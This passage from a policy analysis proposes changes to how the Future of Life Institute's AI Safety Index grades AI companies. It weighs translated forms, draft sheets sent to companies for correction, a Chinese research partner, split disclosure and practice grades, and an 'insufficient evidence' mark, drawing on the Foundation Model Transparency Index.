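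The more likely benefit of a Chinese version of the form is accuracy. It might have prevented Z.ai's conflicting answers about its safety framework, for example. A translator who knew Chinese regulation could also make the form more relevant to the companies by adding questions about filings and content labels.

#### Draft sheets for correction

The evidence is strongest for sharing drafts with companies. This led to changes on nearly a fifth of the indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It also drew a response from DeepSeek, although that is only one case.

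The main drawback is the time this would take. The Stanford-led team spent about two months on company responses, partly because its drafts included scores. The Future of Life Institute could send companies only the evidence, before reviewers grade it, and give them a week or two to reply. Companies would then argue about facts rather than grades. A company that ignored the draft would be no worse off than it is now.

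Companies would mostly correct mistakes that hurt them. Z.ai would have had good reason to report that its emergency measures were in Alibaba Cloud's entry, but Alibaba Cloud would have had little reason to do so. The staff would therefore still have to check for errors that help a company.

#### A Chinese research partner

The Stanford-led team had this kind of help. It had a Chinese-speaking author and thanked several people, including Concordia AI founder Brian Tse, for help in approaching Chinese companies. Yet none of the five Chinese developers it contacted wrote a report. Baidu and 01.AI declined, Z.ai did not reply, and the team wrote the reports on Alibaba and DeepSeek itself.

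Seven of the 18 companies outside China wrote reports, and none of the five Chinese companies did. If seven of the 23 companies had been chosen at random to write reports, there would have been a 13% chance that none were Chinese. The numbers are therefore too small to show that Chinese companies are less willing to do so, but there is also no evidence that a well-connected partner can persuade them.

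A partner would be more useful for finding documents. It would need to search stock exchange filings and company reports as well as Chinese-language pages, which might cost a part-time salary for each edition. A Beijing partner would work under the same government as the companies and might want to stay on good terms with them, so the institute should publish the partner's findings with the links.

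#### Separate grades for disclosure and practice

The Index's reviewers use a single grade to judge both what a company has published and how well it behaves. If these were graded separately, the institute could give DeepSeek a very low mark for disclosure without implying that it knows how the company handles whistleblowers.

If reviewers gave both grades, each would assign up to 108 letters instead of 54. The staff could reduce the work by scoring disclosure with a yes-or-no checklist, as the Stanford-led team does. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, so such scores can be fairly consistent.

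None of these ratings directly tests splitting the grade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does show that asking companies for disclosure can lead them to disclose more. Between 2023 and 2024 its average score rose from 37 to 58, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But in 2025 the average fell to about 41, and only half as many companies wrote reports. Stricter indicators and a different set of companies account for some of the fall.

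#### An "insufficient evidence" mark

This mark would take almost no work to introduce. The institute could use it when a domain's sheet has little evidence about the company itself, as with DeepSeek's entries for Governance & Accountability. Reviewers could go on grading DeepSeek's benchmark results in Current Harms.

CDP's new label is the closest precedent, but CDP will not publish its first scores under the 2026 rules until the end of November. Until then, the number of silent companies cannot be compared with earlier years.

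Marking domains "insufficient evidence" could also raise a silent company's overall score. DeepSeek got a D- for Current Harms, which is worth at least 0.7. If the institute marked DeepSeek's other five domains "insufficient evidence" and left them out of the average, the company's overall score would rise from 0.47 to at least 0.7, and its F would become a D-. To prevent this, the institute would have to withhold the overall score from any company with an ungraded domain.
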